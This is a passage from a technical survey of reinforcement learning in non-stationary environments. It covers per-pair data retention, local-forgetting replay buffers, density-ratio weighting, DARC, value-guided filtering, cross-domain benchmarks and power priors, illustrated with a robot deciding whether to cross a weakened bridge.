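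Suppose each deployment contains 40 bridge crossings and 40 trips through a tunnel, where the robot's chance of success is always 0.8. The 200 old bridge crossings come from five deployments, each with 36 successful crossings. The bridge weakens at the start of the sixth deployment. Since then, the robot has made 30 trips on each route and succeeded 15 times at the bridge and 24 times in the tunnel. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the range for each success probability be the observed rate plus or minus $1/\sqrt N$, which is two standard errors at $p = 0.5$.

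| Past deployments added | Range for the bridge | Bridge values in common so far | Range for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.62–0.98 |
| 1 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 2 | 0.70–0.89 | none | 0.70–0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78–0.91 | none | 0.73–0.87 |

For the bridge, the robot keeps data from one old deployment and drops data from the other four. The value closest to even odds is 0.61, so it takes the detour. For the tunnel, it keeps data from all five, which gives a margin of ±0.07. If it had kept only one old deployment for the tunnel too, the margin would have been ±0.12.

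The ranges in the formal guarantee are more than two and a half times as wide in this example, because they must hold for all pairs, histories and moments at once. With ranges that wide, five stored deployments and $\delta = 0.05$, the new crossings would never conflict with the 200 old ones. The old crossings would stay in the estimate until their deployments passed the limit $B$. To make the test respond at this scale, a designer has to narrow the ranges and give up the guarantee.

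### Why small changes need no special treatment

The proof allows for the 40 crossings that the robot in the example kept from before the change. It considers the longest history that contains only valid data, which here is the 30 crossings since the bridge weakened. With high probability, the true value lies in the range of this history and of every shorter one. These ranges therefore have a value in common, so the learner does not stop before it reaches this history.

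The learner may go further and include stale data, but its estimate must still lie within every earlier range. The true value and the estimate therefore both lie in the range the learner would have used if it had known the change point, so they differ by at most the width of that range. At the bridge, stale crossings can move the estimate only between 0.32 and 0.68. If the change is too small to cause a conflict, the learner keeps the old data and the same limit applies.

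Other methods require the change to have a minimum size. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines data from a source environment with new experience, assumes a "$\beta$-separable" shift, meaning that the dynamics of each state-action pair are either identical in the two environments or differ by at least $\beta$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.2$, the theory would cover a bridge whose success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but not one whose probability falls to 0.8. The assumption lets the learner sort pairs into changed and unchanged with a limited number of samples, a step that Maity and colleagues skip.

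### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee requires known deployment boundaries and a known limit $\epsilon$ on both the share of reward entries and the share of transition probabilities that change at any one boundary. The observations must also be independent, each with probability at least $v$ of coming from any given state-action pair. The learner's policy therefore does not determine what it observes, which is a strong assumption for a robot that collects its own data.

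Under these conditions, with $B = 1/\epsilon$ rounded up, the long-run average loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\epsilon/H},$$

ignoring logarithms and treating the other quantities as fixed, when $S\epsilon \le 2$. The average includes the policies the learner uses at the very start of each deployment, before it has any new data.

A rough calculation explains the form of the result. If changes are spread evenly, a given entry changes once every $1/\epsilon$ deployments, so $H/\epsilon$ observations pass between its changes. The estimation error after $t$ observations is of order $1/\sqrt t$, so its average over $H/\epsilon$ observations is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon/H}$. A learner that starts afresh at every boundary has at most $H$ observations, so its error is of order $\sqrt{1/H}$. The general bound on policy loss given earlier converts these model errors into lost return, so selective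 memory reduces the loss by a factor of about 7 when $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and 14 when it is 0.005. Deployments older than $1/\epsilon$ add little, because a typical entry has changed since then.

The condition on $S\epsilon$ arises because probabilities sum to one. Changing a pair's next-state distribution alters at least two of its entries, so changes to a share $\epsilon$ of all entries can affect up to a share $S\epsilon/2$ of the distributions. With 50 states and $\epsilon = 0.02$, half of the distributions may change at every boundary, and at $S\epsilon = 2$ all of them may change.

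The full bound also contains a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of pairs multiplied by the largest share of discounted time that any policy can spend on one pair. In the worst case, $\kappa$ equals the number of pairs, which completely cancels the benefit of small $\epsilon$ when there are 200 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.005$. This is reasonable, because good data about the other roads doesn't help a robot if the bridge it depends on is what changes every time. Even with $\kappa$ at its smallest possible value and constant factors left out, the bound for 50 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$ drops below the largest possible loss only when a deployment has about 31,000 observations.

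The assumption of known boundaries may be the easiest to drop, because the central step of the proof depends on the total number of changes, not on whether they come at regular intervals. A learner that treated each observation as a separate deployment should therefore get a similar bound without knowing the boundaries, but it would have to store and compare about $H$ times as many histories.

### The 50-state experiment

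Maity and colleagues tested the method in the 50-state environment where the pooled learner's loss kept rising. They also gave the same observations to a learner that restarted at each boundary and to a "shared history" learner, which applied the shortest history selected for any entry to all entries. Over the last 40 deployments, averaged over 50 runs, separate histories gave 28.2 percent less loss than the shared history when four reward entries and four next-state distributions changed at each boundary ($\epsilon = 0.02$). The reduction was 65.2 percent when one of each changed ($\epsilon = 0.005$).

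The advantage of separate histories is larger when changes are rarer, because one changed entry shortens the shared history while almost all the separate histories keep growing. The restarting learner did worst early in each deployment, when it had little data.

The test conditions favored the method. Boundaries were known and samples were independent, as the theory requires. Rewards changed only in a fixed fifth of the pairs and transitions only in another fixed fifth, so most entries stayed valid throughout. There were also only four changed distributions, far fewer than the 100 that the theory allows at $\epsilon = 0.02$. The experiment shows how much data a single cut-off date can waste when changes are sparse, but it does not test the method on data collected by a learner's own policy.

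### Local forgetting in a replay buffer

A neural learner with continuous states or images cannot keep counts for every state-action pair, so the local forgetting buffer of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues works with neighbourhoods of similar states instead. When a new transition arrives, the learner finds the stored transitions that start within a distance $D_{\text{local}}$ of the new one's starting state. If there are at least $N_{\text{local}}$ of them, it deletes the oldest before storing the new one. Data from places the learner does not visit therefore stays in the buffer.

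The distance comes from a network $f$ that maps each state to a vector. The learner trains it on transitions from random actions at the start, by minimising

$$\sum \left[\|f(s)-f(s')\|^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s}\|f(s)-f(\bar s)\|^2\Big)^2\right].$$

Here $s'$ is a state one action away from $s$, the states $\bar s$ are other states chosen at random, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second pushes the random states away until their squared distances add up to about $\beta$. The network stays fixed after this training.

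Local forgetting passed the local-change tests that ordinary buffers fail. In the Mountain Car version, a neural Dyna-Q learner using it came close to the best possible return after the change with about 30,000 stored transitions. With the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million, the learner did not adapt. On a small grid seen as images, local forgetting stored 25,600 transitions and the best ordinary buffer stored 1.8 million. The two largest ordinary buffers on the grid did nearly as well for a while, when they had enough new data to outweigh the stale rewards and still held enough data from elsewhere, but their performance then declined. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with local forgetting. At the target whose reward had fallen from 4 to 1, DreamerV2 predicted about 1 with local forgetting and about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer.

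Local forgetting is a sliding window that counts visits to a place instead of steps of the whole run. It does not test whether anything has changed. With $N_{\text{local}} = 100$, the robot would need 69 crossings of the weakened bridge before its estimate fell below 0.625, about the same as with the global window of 99 crossings. But with local forgetting, these crossings do not push out data from other roads.

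In Mountain Car, the best setting kept one transition per neighbourhood, which works when an action always has the same result. At the bridge, a model trained on one crossing would predict the same outcome for every crossing. The neighbourhood also depends on the starting state but not the action, so once the robot switched to the detour, each detour trip would delete an old transition from the fork. After 100 trips, no crossings would be left in the data. Counting neighbours separately for each action would prevent this.

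All these tests changed only rewards, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that changing dynamics would also require updating the distance. If the bridge collapses, its two ends are no longer one action apart, but the fixed network still places them close together. Random actions may also fail to cover a large environment. In the version for PlaNet and DreamerV2, which train on sequences, the learner keeps the recorded trajectories and masks only the rewards of forgotten states. After a change in dynamics, a world model trained this way would keep learning from outdated transitions unless those were masked too.

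*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead divides the state space into regions, each with its own list of data and its own part of the model. The learner groups states by reward and trains a classifier to recognise rewards unlike those it has seen. When such a reward appears in a region, the learner clears that region's list and retrains only that part of the model. It adapted faster than local forgetting in all the tests, presumably because it drops a region's stale data all at once. Keeping a full model for each of three regions took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary learner, while a single network with three reward outputs took about the same as an ordinary learner.

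The paper also reports similar results on a harder test in which the changed zone became slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2. The dynamics changed in this test, but so did the reward, which is what the detector monitors. The design that freezes everything except the region's reward output after the alarm cannot learn about the slipping, so its success shows that the task could be solved without an accurate model of the new dynamics.

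### When only some variables change

A heavier load affects the robot on every road, so no part of the map keeps its old dynamics. But the load may affect only some of the robot's state variables, such as its speed. A factored model uses this by predicting each state variable separately from the few variables that influence it. If the battery level does not affect whether a crossing succeeds, the model can pool crossings at every battery level into one estimate, so the robot needs less new data after a change.

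Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, add hidden change factors $\theta_t$ to such a model. The next value of variable $i$ is

$$s_{i,t} = f_i\left(c_i^{s}\odot s_{t-1},\; c_i^{a}\odot a_{t-1},\; c_i^{\theta}\odot\theta_t,\; \text{noise}\right).$$

Each $c_i$ is a list of ones and zeros, and the multiplication $\odot$ removes every input marked zero. The functions $f_i$ and the lists stay fixed, while $\theta_t$ represents everything that changes, such as the wind or the robot's mass. A recurrent network infers $\theta_t$ from recent experience, and the policy also receives it as an input. The learner stores the inferred $\theta_t$ with each transition. Old data remain usable after the dynamics change because $\theta_t$ can account for the difference, so the model can still learn the shared functions from those data.

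Feng and colleagues prove that the data are enough to identify which state variables the hidden factors affect. The proof assumes that every statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the model and that there are no other hidden causes. It does not cover learning from images, where the learner must also learn the state variables from the pixels.

In simulations of a running body, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, the method got higher returns than four earlier methods, three of them designed for changing environments. Its lead on the running body grew when changes came faster and when wind, gravity and the target speed changed together. When the researchers removed components one at a time, the factored structure accounted for the largest gain. The arm experiments changed only the target position, so they did not test changes in dynamics.

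The method assumes that abrupt changes come at known times, so it would need a separate detector at the bridge. Learning the structure also takes a lot of computation. Because the lists are fixed, the method can represent a change that removes an influence, but not one that adds an influence the lists exclude. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) addresses part of this limitation with a model that can add state variables when a new task brings new objects or dynamics.

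Two other world models build on the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, which holds that natural changes usually alter only a few of the causal mechanisms behind the data. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) learns a causal structure over compressed states, identifies which mechanisms have changed and relearns only those. *SPARTAN* (2024) lets the structure vary from moment to moment, since two objects may influence each other only when they touch, and reports adapting from a few examples. Both methods depend on how well the learned variables match the mechanisms that change. For example, if a network spreads the effect of friction over all its variables, a change in friction alters many of its learned mechanisms instead of a few.

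### Global changes and neglected places

All these methods assume that anything the learner has not rechecked is still the same. A global change makes this assumption wrong almost everywhere. *ε-WM* (2026), a world model for robots, considers lasting changes in payload, friction or motor strength that occur at an unknown time, and notes that only recent transitions reveal them. Its model therefore predicts from a short stretch of recent transitions. After such a change, local forgetting would correct the model only in the places the robot revisits and keep stale data everywhere else.

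Separate histories are also slow to respond to a global change, because each pair's change has to be detected from that pair's data alone. Suppose that all 200 roads on a map weakened from 0.9 to 0.5 together. A separate CUSUM for each road needs about 14 trips on that road, or 2,800 trips in total. A single CUSUM that adds up the evidence from every road needs only about 14. If only one road changes, separate CUSUMs are faster, because the 199 unchanged roads keep pulling the combined sum back towards zero.

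Places the robot no longer visits cause a different problem. If somebody repairs the bridge while the robot is taking the detour, the current deployment contains no crossings. In the algorithm of Maity and colleagues, the confidence set for a pair with no visits includes every distribution, so no old data can conflict with it. The robot therefore keeps the longest history available, in which the bridge is bad. The theory assumes that each pair has a probability of at least $v$, which excludes this case, and the bound grows as $1/\sqrt v$. If the rarest pair comes up once in 10,000 observations instead of once in 200, the bound is about seven times as high. A learner that chooses its own actions has to get that coverage by probing, as the robot does at the bridge and as *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* does with test movements for each motor.

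The learner could also use what it finds in the places it revisits to weight its old data from the places it doesn't. If nine of the ten roads it has driven lately have changed, the eleventh probably has too, and its old data should get less weight even without a new trip. If only one of the ten has changed, the default of keeping the old data is probably right. Neither separate histories nor local forgetting includes this inference, although the selected histories already contain the information required for it.

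## Weighting single transitions from old regimes and source environments

With a separate history for each road, the robot keeps or drops a road's old data in blocks. But some of the bridge's 200 old crossings are more misleading than others. Crossings rarely failed when the bridge was sound, and half of them fail now that it is weakened, so the old record has too large a share of successes. The robot could correct this by giving each old failure more weight and each old success less.

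Most methods for weighting single transitions come from research on transferring experience between environments, usually from a simulator to a real robot. They also apply to an environment that has changed, if the learner treats the old regime as a source environment and the present regime as the target, where it has to do well. Unlike a simulator, the old regime can no longer produce data. However, *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) counts a learned approximate model as a possible source, so a learner could keep a copy of its old transition model and generate data from it.

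The learner must also label its own data as old or fresh, and it may get the change point wrong. Suppose the robot has made 20 crossings since the change, 10 of them successful, but places the change point ten crossings too early. Its "fresh" data then include about nine old successes and one old failure. The robot estimates a success rate of 19/30, or 0.63, and keeps using the bridge.

### The density ratio

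The weight that corrects the mix exactly is the density ratio,

$$w(s,a,s') = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

For any function $f$ of the next state, such as a model's prediction loss, the weighted average under the old dynamics equals the plain average under the new ones:

$$\sum_{s'} P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s,a,s')\,f(s') = \sum_{s'} P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s').$$

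On average, fitting a model to weighted old data is the same as fitting it to data from the present regime. This requires overlap, meaning that every outcome possible now must have been possible before.

At the bridge, an old success gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and an old failure $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The 180 successes and the 20 failures then each have a total weight of 100, and the estimate is exactly 0.5. The effective sample size is

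$$\frac{(180 \times 0.556 + 20 \times 5)^2}{180 \times 0.556^2 + 20 \times 5^2} = \frac{200^2}{556} = 72.$$

The effective sample size is well below 200 because half of the weight is on only 20 crossings. For large samples, it is the number of observations divided by the mean squared weight, which is 2.78 here. Weights multiply over a sequence of steps, so the mean squared weight for ten crossings in a row is $2.78^{10}$, or about 27,000, which is a good reason to weight single transitions instead of whole trajectories.

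If the old bridge had failed only once in 1,000 crossings, the weight of a failure would be 500. A record of 200 crossings would have an 82 percent chance of containing no failure, in which case the weighted estimate of $p$ would be 1. With one failure on record, the estimate would be 0.17 and the effective sample size would be 1.4. The weights are useless in practice here, even though the overlap condition holds.

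The usual remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline that clips them to between 0.0001 and 1. On the original bridge record, this would cut the weight of a failure from 5 to 1 and raise the effective sample size from 72 to 191, but the estimate would be $100/120 = 0.83$ and the robot would keep crossing. The robot would choose the detour only if the limit were above 3. Clipping at 1 still lets the learner give less weight to outcomes that have become rarer, but it prevents the learner from giving more weight to outcomes that have become more common, which is the important correction at the weakened bridge.

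### The weights require the answer

The calculation used $p = 0.5$, the number the robot is trying to find. If the robot guesses another value $q$, the weights are $q/0.9$ and $(1-q)/0.1$. The successes then have a total weight of $200q$ and the failures $200(1-q)$, so the weighted estimate always equals the guess $q$.

The robot could take its guess from the 20 fresh crossings, but then the old crossings would add no information beyond the fresh ones and would make the estimate look more reliable than it is. The weighted set of 220 crossings has an effective sample size of 84, which suggests a standard error of 0.055. The true standard error is still 0.112, because all the information about the present bridge comes from the 20 fresh crossings.

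Weighting helps only if the ratio is easier to learn than the dynamics. Suppose a robot's map has 50 bridges, each with its own failure rate and 200 old crossings, and a storm multiplies all the failure rates by the same unknown factor. The present dynamics have 50 unknown probabilities, but the ratio depends on only one new number. If the old rates average 10 percent, and 30 of 100 new crossings spread evenly over the map fail, the factor is about 3. The robot can now correct its data even for bridges it has not crossed since the storm. A failure rate of 5 percent should now be 15 percent, which leaves the bridge the better route, but a rate of 15 percent should now be 45 percent, which makes the detour better.

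All the methods below rely on an assumption of this kind, usually that a smooth function or neural network can generalise the ratio from the places the learner has revisited to the rest.

### Weights from Gaussian processes

*Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) estimates the ratio by fitting Gaussian processes to each source environment and to the target. It uses the weights in fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a value function to stored transitions. The method first learns the target's rewards with one set of weights, then uses those learned rewards and a second set of weights for the transitions. With a single combined weight, a toll on the bridge could make every old crossing look irrelevant, even though the record of successes and failures would still be correct.

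The predictions are uncertain, so Tirinzoni and colleagues use the expected weight instead of the ratio of the two best guesses. Let $x$ be the observed outcome and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, taken here as equal in both environments. Let the Gaussian processes predict means $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and $\mu_{\text{old}}$ with variances $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 - v_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_{\text{new}},\, \sigma^2 + v_{\text{new}})}{\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_{\text{old}},\, \sigma^2 - v_{\text{old}})},$$

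where $\mathcal N(x \mid \mu, v)$ is the density at $x$ of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The expectation is infinite if $v_{\text{old}}$ exceeds the noise variance. Tirinzoni and colleagues consider this rare, because the old model only has to predict transitions it was trained on. They also recommend overestimating the noise, and in one experiment set it to ten times its true value.

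The variance of the new prediction can also cause problems. Suppose a road used to take 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and now appears to take 6. The table compares the weights when the new mean is known exactly with the weights when it is uncertain by 1 minute.

| Old trip time | Weight, new mean known | Weight, new mean uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.22 | 0.43 |
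| 5 minutes | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 6 minutes | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| 8 minutes | 12.2 | 23.4 |

Uncertainty makes the weights of ordinary trips more equal, so the learner uses more of its old data while it knows little about the new regime. But it also increases the weights of extreme trips. Once the uncertainty about the new mean is as large as the noise in a single trip, the mean squared weight is infinite. This is roughly the case on a road that the robot has driven at most once since the change. Tirinzoni and colleagues' error bound assumes that the mean squared weight is finite. The bound also includes the distance between the estimated and true weights, so the circularity reappears.

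In the experiments, the weighted method did well with only a few episodes from the target. In a navigation task whose dynamics varied with the position of puddles, it quickly learned the optimal policy and did about as well as it did with the true weights. A method that selected samples by a similarity score did worse at first because it transferred samples that did not fit, and another that assumed shared dynamics never found the optimal policy. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the weighted method transferred many transitions early on and discarded most of them once it had enough target data.

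The third task was to control a new water reservoir using 30 years of simulated records from each of six others. The weighted method immediately did better than the expert policy that had produced the records, while the similarity-based method started well and then got worse. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared their method with other transfer methods and with fitted Q-iteration on target data alone, but not with planning directly in the Gaussian process for the target, which their method has to fit anyway. It is therefore unclear how much the weighted source data add to that model.

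### Two classifiers and a corrected reward

Eysenbach and colleagues avoid modelling either set of dynamics. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), trains one classifier to judge from $s$, $a$ and $s'$ whether a transition is old or new, and another to judge from $s$ and $a$ alone. By Bayes' rule, the first classifier's odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{new}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{old}\mid s,a,s')} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{new}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{old}\mid s,a)}.$$

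The last factor is the second classifier's odds, so dividing the first classifier's odds by it gives the density ratio. At the bridge, 10 of the 190 successes are new, so the first classifier's odds are $10/180$. The second classifier's odds, which cover all crossings, are $20/200$. The quotient is 0.56, the same weight as before. Without the second classifier, the robot would confuse a change in the bridge with a change in how often it crosses. In the experiments, DARC did considerably worse with only one classifier.

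DARC does not use the ratio as a weight. It trains a policy in the source environment and adds the logarithm of the ratio, $\Delta r = \log(P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})$, to the reward. To derive this, Eysenbach and colleagues define an ideal distribution over trajectories $\tau$, in which the new dynamics hold and trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely:

$$p(\tau) \propto p_1(s_1)\prod_t P_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

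In the source, a policy $\pi$ produces trajectories with probability

$$q(\tau) = p_1(s_1)\prod_t P_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

They choose the policy that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$, in which the starting distribution $p_1$ cancels. The remaining task is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \Delta r_t - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

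The last term rewards randomness in the policy, as soft actor-critic already does. The correction discourages the policy from relying on transitions that the new dynamics make unlikely.

For the bridge, the corrections are $-0.588$ for a success and $+1.609$ for a failure, the same log-likelihood ratios that CUSUM adds up. Under the old dynamics they average $-0.368$. With rewards in minutes, and ignoring the randomness term, crossing the old bridge is worth $-2.8 - 0.37 = -3.17$, so the policy still prefers it to the detour at $-5$. With rewards in hours, the correction outweighs the rewards and the policy takes the detour, but it would also do so after the harmless fall to 0.7. Any reward unit between about 6 and 19 minutes gives the right choice in both cases, but the robot could identify that range only if it already knew the effect of each change.

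The average correction is never positive, because it is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it penalises improvements too. If the old data come from the weakened bridge, which has since been repaired, the correction makes crossing look even worse. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is near-optimal in the target only if the best policy there earns a similar reward in the source. The repaired bridge does not meet that condition.

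The DARC experiments used simulated robots with a joint disabled only in the target, and a running body that met an obstacle only in the target. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a learner trained entirely in the target, using one-fifth to one-tenth as much target experience. Weighting samples by the same ratio worked poorly, as expected from its numerical instability. The obstacle task did not fully satisfy the overlap condition, because the source had no obstacle for the body to bounce off, but DARC still did well. It worked best on tasks that had several solutions, at least one of which still worked in the target.

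The corrected reward makes the policy's trajectories in the source resemble good trajectories in the target, but the same actions may lead to different states under the target's dynamics. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) reports that performance usually drops when DARC's policy is used in the target. Its method therefore trains a second policy to reproduce DARC's source trajectories under the target's dynamics.

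### Filtering by value

A transition can be very unlikely under the new dynamics and still give the learner the right value. If the robot now comes off the bridge on the left of the far bank instead of the right, every old crossing ends in the wrong state, but the rest of the trip may take just as long. Xu and colleagues show the effect of ignoring this in a small grid world whose layout differs between source and target. DARC penalised the moves whose results differed, and its agent never left the first room, even though the states those moves led to had nearly the same value in the target.

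Their alternative is based on the bound

$$\eta_{\text{new}}(\pi) \ge \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{old}}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{new}}}[V(s')]\right|.$$

Here $\eta$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ in each environment, $V$ is its value in the target, and the outer expectation is over the states and actions it visits in the source. The value bound depends only on differences that affect later reward, whereas the comparable bound for differences in dynamics assumes the worst case, in which all misplaced probability moves from the best state to the worst.

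Value-guided data filtering (VGDF) applies this in four steps:

1. It trains an ensemble of transition models on the scarce target data.
2. For each source transition, the models predict where the same action would lead in the target, and the learner estimates the value of each predicted state.
3. It fits a normal distribution to these values and computes how likely the value of the actual next state is under it.
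4. It keeps the 25 percent of each source batch with the highest likelihood and trains on them together with target data.

VGDF always keeps a quarter of the source data, whether nothing or everything has changed. It is also unsuited to outcomes that depend on chance. Suppose the bridge's success rate has fallen to 0.55, so that a crossing takes 5.6 minutes on average. Successful crossings are closer to this average than failed ones (3.6 minutes away rather than 4.4), so the filter would keep only successes. If half of the training data were these successes and the other half fresh crossings, the learner would estimate $p$ at about 0.78 and keep using the bridge. Density-ratio weights do not have this problem, and it matters less for simulated robots, whose movements are nearly deterministic.

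Xu and colleagues tested VGDF on four simulated bodies, each with either restricted joints or resized limbs in the target environment, for eight cases in total. The learners had a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. VGDF beat clipped density-ratio weights in all eight cases, and in four it did at least as well as a learner with a million target steps. In two cases, training a policy in the source and then continuing its training in the target worked better than VGDF.

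Without a filter, the learner did exceptionally well with restricted joints but failed with resized limbs. Xu and colleagues suggest that restricted joints change the dynamics less. But for the four-legged robot, their measure shows a smaller mismatch with the source for resized limbs than for restricted joints, so the measure does not reliably predict when filtering is necessary.

Other filters use different scores. *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores transitions with a network trained to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Optimal-transport filters favour source transitions that lie close to target transitions when the two sets are matched to minimise total distance. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) requires agreement in both dynamics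 and value.

No filter can supply transitions that the source never contained, as *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An alternative is to learn the target's dynamics from both datasets and generate new transitions. *MOBODY* (2025) does this with a world model that uses the same compressed state and transition function for both environments but encodes actions separately for each. This suits a motor at half strength, because a full command now does what a half command used to do, and the old data remain correct once the model has relearned what each command does. It suits a weakened bridge less well, because no old command had a success rate of 0.5.

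### Where source data hurt

Researchers long tested these methods on environments they built themselves. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark with simulated walking and running bodies, mazes and a robot hand. The target environment may have a tenth to five times the usual friction or gravity, restricted joints, resized limbs or a different maze. The fixed target datasets usually have only 5,000 transitions, so that the learner cannot ignore the source data. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this limit.

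No method did best across all the shifts. Training on the source and target datasets as if they came from one environment often did about as well as methods designed to handle the mismatch, and sometimes did better. Density-ratio weights from classifiers often did worse than DARC's reward correction. Expert source data did not reliably help more than mediocre data, and performance in the source did not predict performance in the target. In the mazes, no method achieved a meaningful return.

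*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) provides a newer comparison on the same benchmark, using about a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions, without further interaction. The method learns how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones in the source, then applies this difference to low-reward target transitions to create additional data.

The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The 24 tasks involve changes in gravity or body shape. The eight tasks are those where both datasets come from a medium-quality policy. RIFT and both "pooled" rows use the same learner, implicit Q-learning.

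| Use of the source data | 24 tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled with the target data | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Reward correction from classifiers (offline DARC) | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| Contrastive filter | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| Optimal-transport filter | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Corrected transitions, then filtered | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| Pooled, with half or none of each batch from the source | not reported | 44.9 |
| RIFT | 54.9 | 56.4 |

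The reward correction and the contrastive filter hardly improved on plain pooling, and on some tasks filtering made results worse. For example, for a two-legged walker with a changed body and source data from a learner's replay buffer, pooling scored 41.5, the contrastive filter 24.2 and the optimal-transport filter 17.9.

The second-to-last row is the most informative. Won and colleagues ran the pooled learner with half of each batch drawn from the target and with all of it, and reported the better result for each task. This crude choice beat both filters on the eight tasks. For a hopping body under halved gravity, it scored 52.7, compared with 11.2 for the published pooled result. The comparison somewhat favours this choice, because Won and colleagues made it by measuring returns in the target, which a learner restricted to stored data cannot do. The published results also come from another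 group's runs. Even so, the gap suggests that the share of source data can matter more than which source transitions the learner picks.

These benchmarks are also easier than an unannounced change in one respect, because every transition has a correct label and no method has to handle a misplaced change point.

### Few fresh data after a change

A learner has fewer than 5,000 target transitions when an alarm goes off. Yang's detector, for example, responded 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled. Won and colleagues found that RIFT beat the better pooled version with 1,000 or 2,500 target transitions but did worse with 500. Having few target transitions is also a problem for classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC performed poorly unless they added random noise to the classifiers' inputs, probably because the classifiers overfit.

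At this stage, it is safer to estimate a single number. The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000 for reusing data from earlier studies, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{all data}) \;\propto\; L(\theta \mid \text{fresh})\;L(\theta \mid \text{old})^{\alpha}\;p_0(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the unknown parameters, $L$ the likelihood and $p_0$ the prior. The learner pools all the data when $\alpha = 1$ and ignores the old data when $\alpha = 0$. A neural transition model can do the same by multiplying the loss on every old transition by $\alpha$. The weights cannot grow without bound, and the old and new data need not overlap. However, because every old transition gets the same weight, the method reduces the bias from old data without correcting the mix of transitions within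 it.

With a flat prior, the robot's most probable value for $p$ after its 20 fresh crossings is

$$\frac{10 + 180\alpha}{20 + 200\alpha}.$$

The robot takes the detour only if $\alpha$ is below 0.045. The best single weight from the earlier calculation corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.008.

The fresh data can help choose $\alpha$. For each value, the robot computes the probability of its 20 fresh outcomes, starting from the old data discounted by that $\alpha$. If 10 of the outcomes are successes, they are about 1,560 times as probable at $\alpha = 0$ as at $\alpha = 1$, and four times as probable at $\alpha = 0$ as at $\alpha = 0.05$. If 18 are successes, they are almost six times as probable at $\alpha = 1$ as at $\alpha = 0$.

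A single $\alpha$ for the whole map would fail if only the bridge had changed. Suppose 20 other roads each have 200 old trips with 180 successes and 20 fresh trips with 18 successes. Taken together, the fresh data fit $\alpha = 1$ better than any value low enough to make the robot take the detour, so the robot would need a separate $\alpha$ for the bridge.

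## Which replay data deep world models should keep

A robot that stores its experience as counts can calculate how useful an old crossing still is. A deep world model doesn't allow this calculation because all the stored data shape the same network weights, so researchers have to test which data to keep. Two 2026 studies from Brown University, both with Everest Yang as first author, report such tests, mainly with DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. In one, Yang compares ways of responding to a single lasting change. In the other, Yang and colleagues vary the size of the change and let the old dynamics return.

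### Cutting the buffer or restarting the model

Yang trained one walker until it had converged, saved it with its buffer, and started every run from this saved agent. After 40,000 more frames, either gravity doubled or the motor gain (how strongly the motors respond to a command) fell by half. The agent then did one of three things for 90,000 frames:

- It kept training on its full buffer.
- It cut the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the newest 10,000 and kept its networks as they were.
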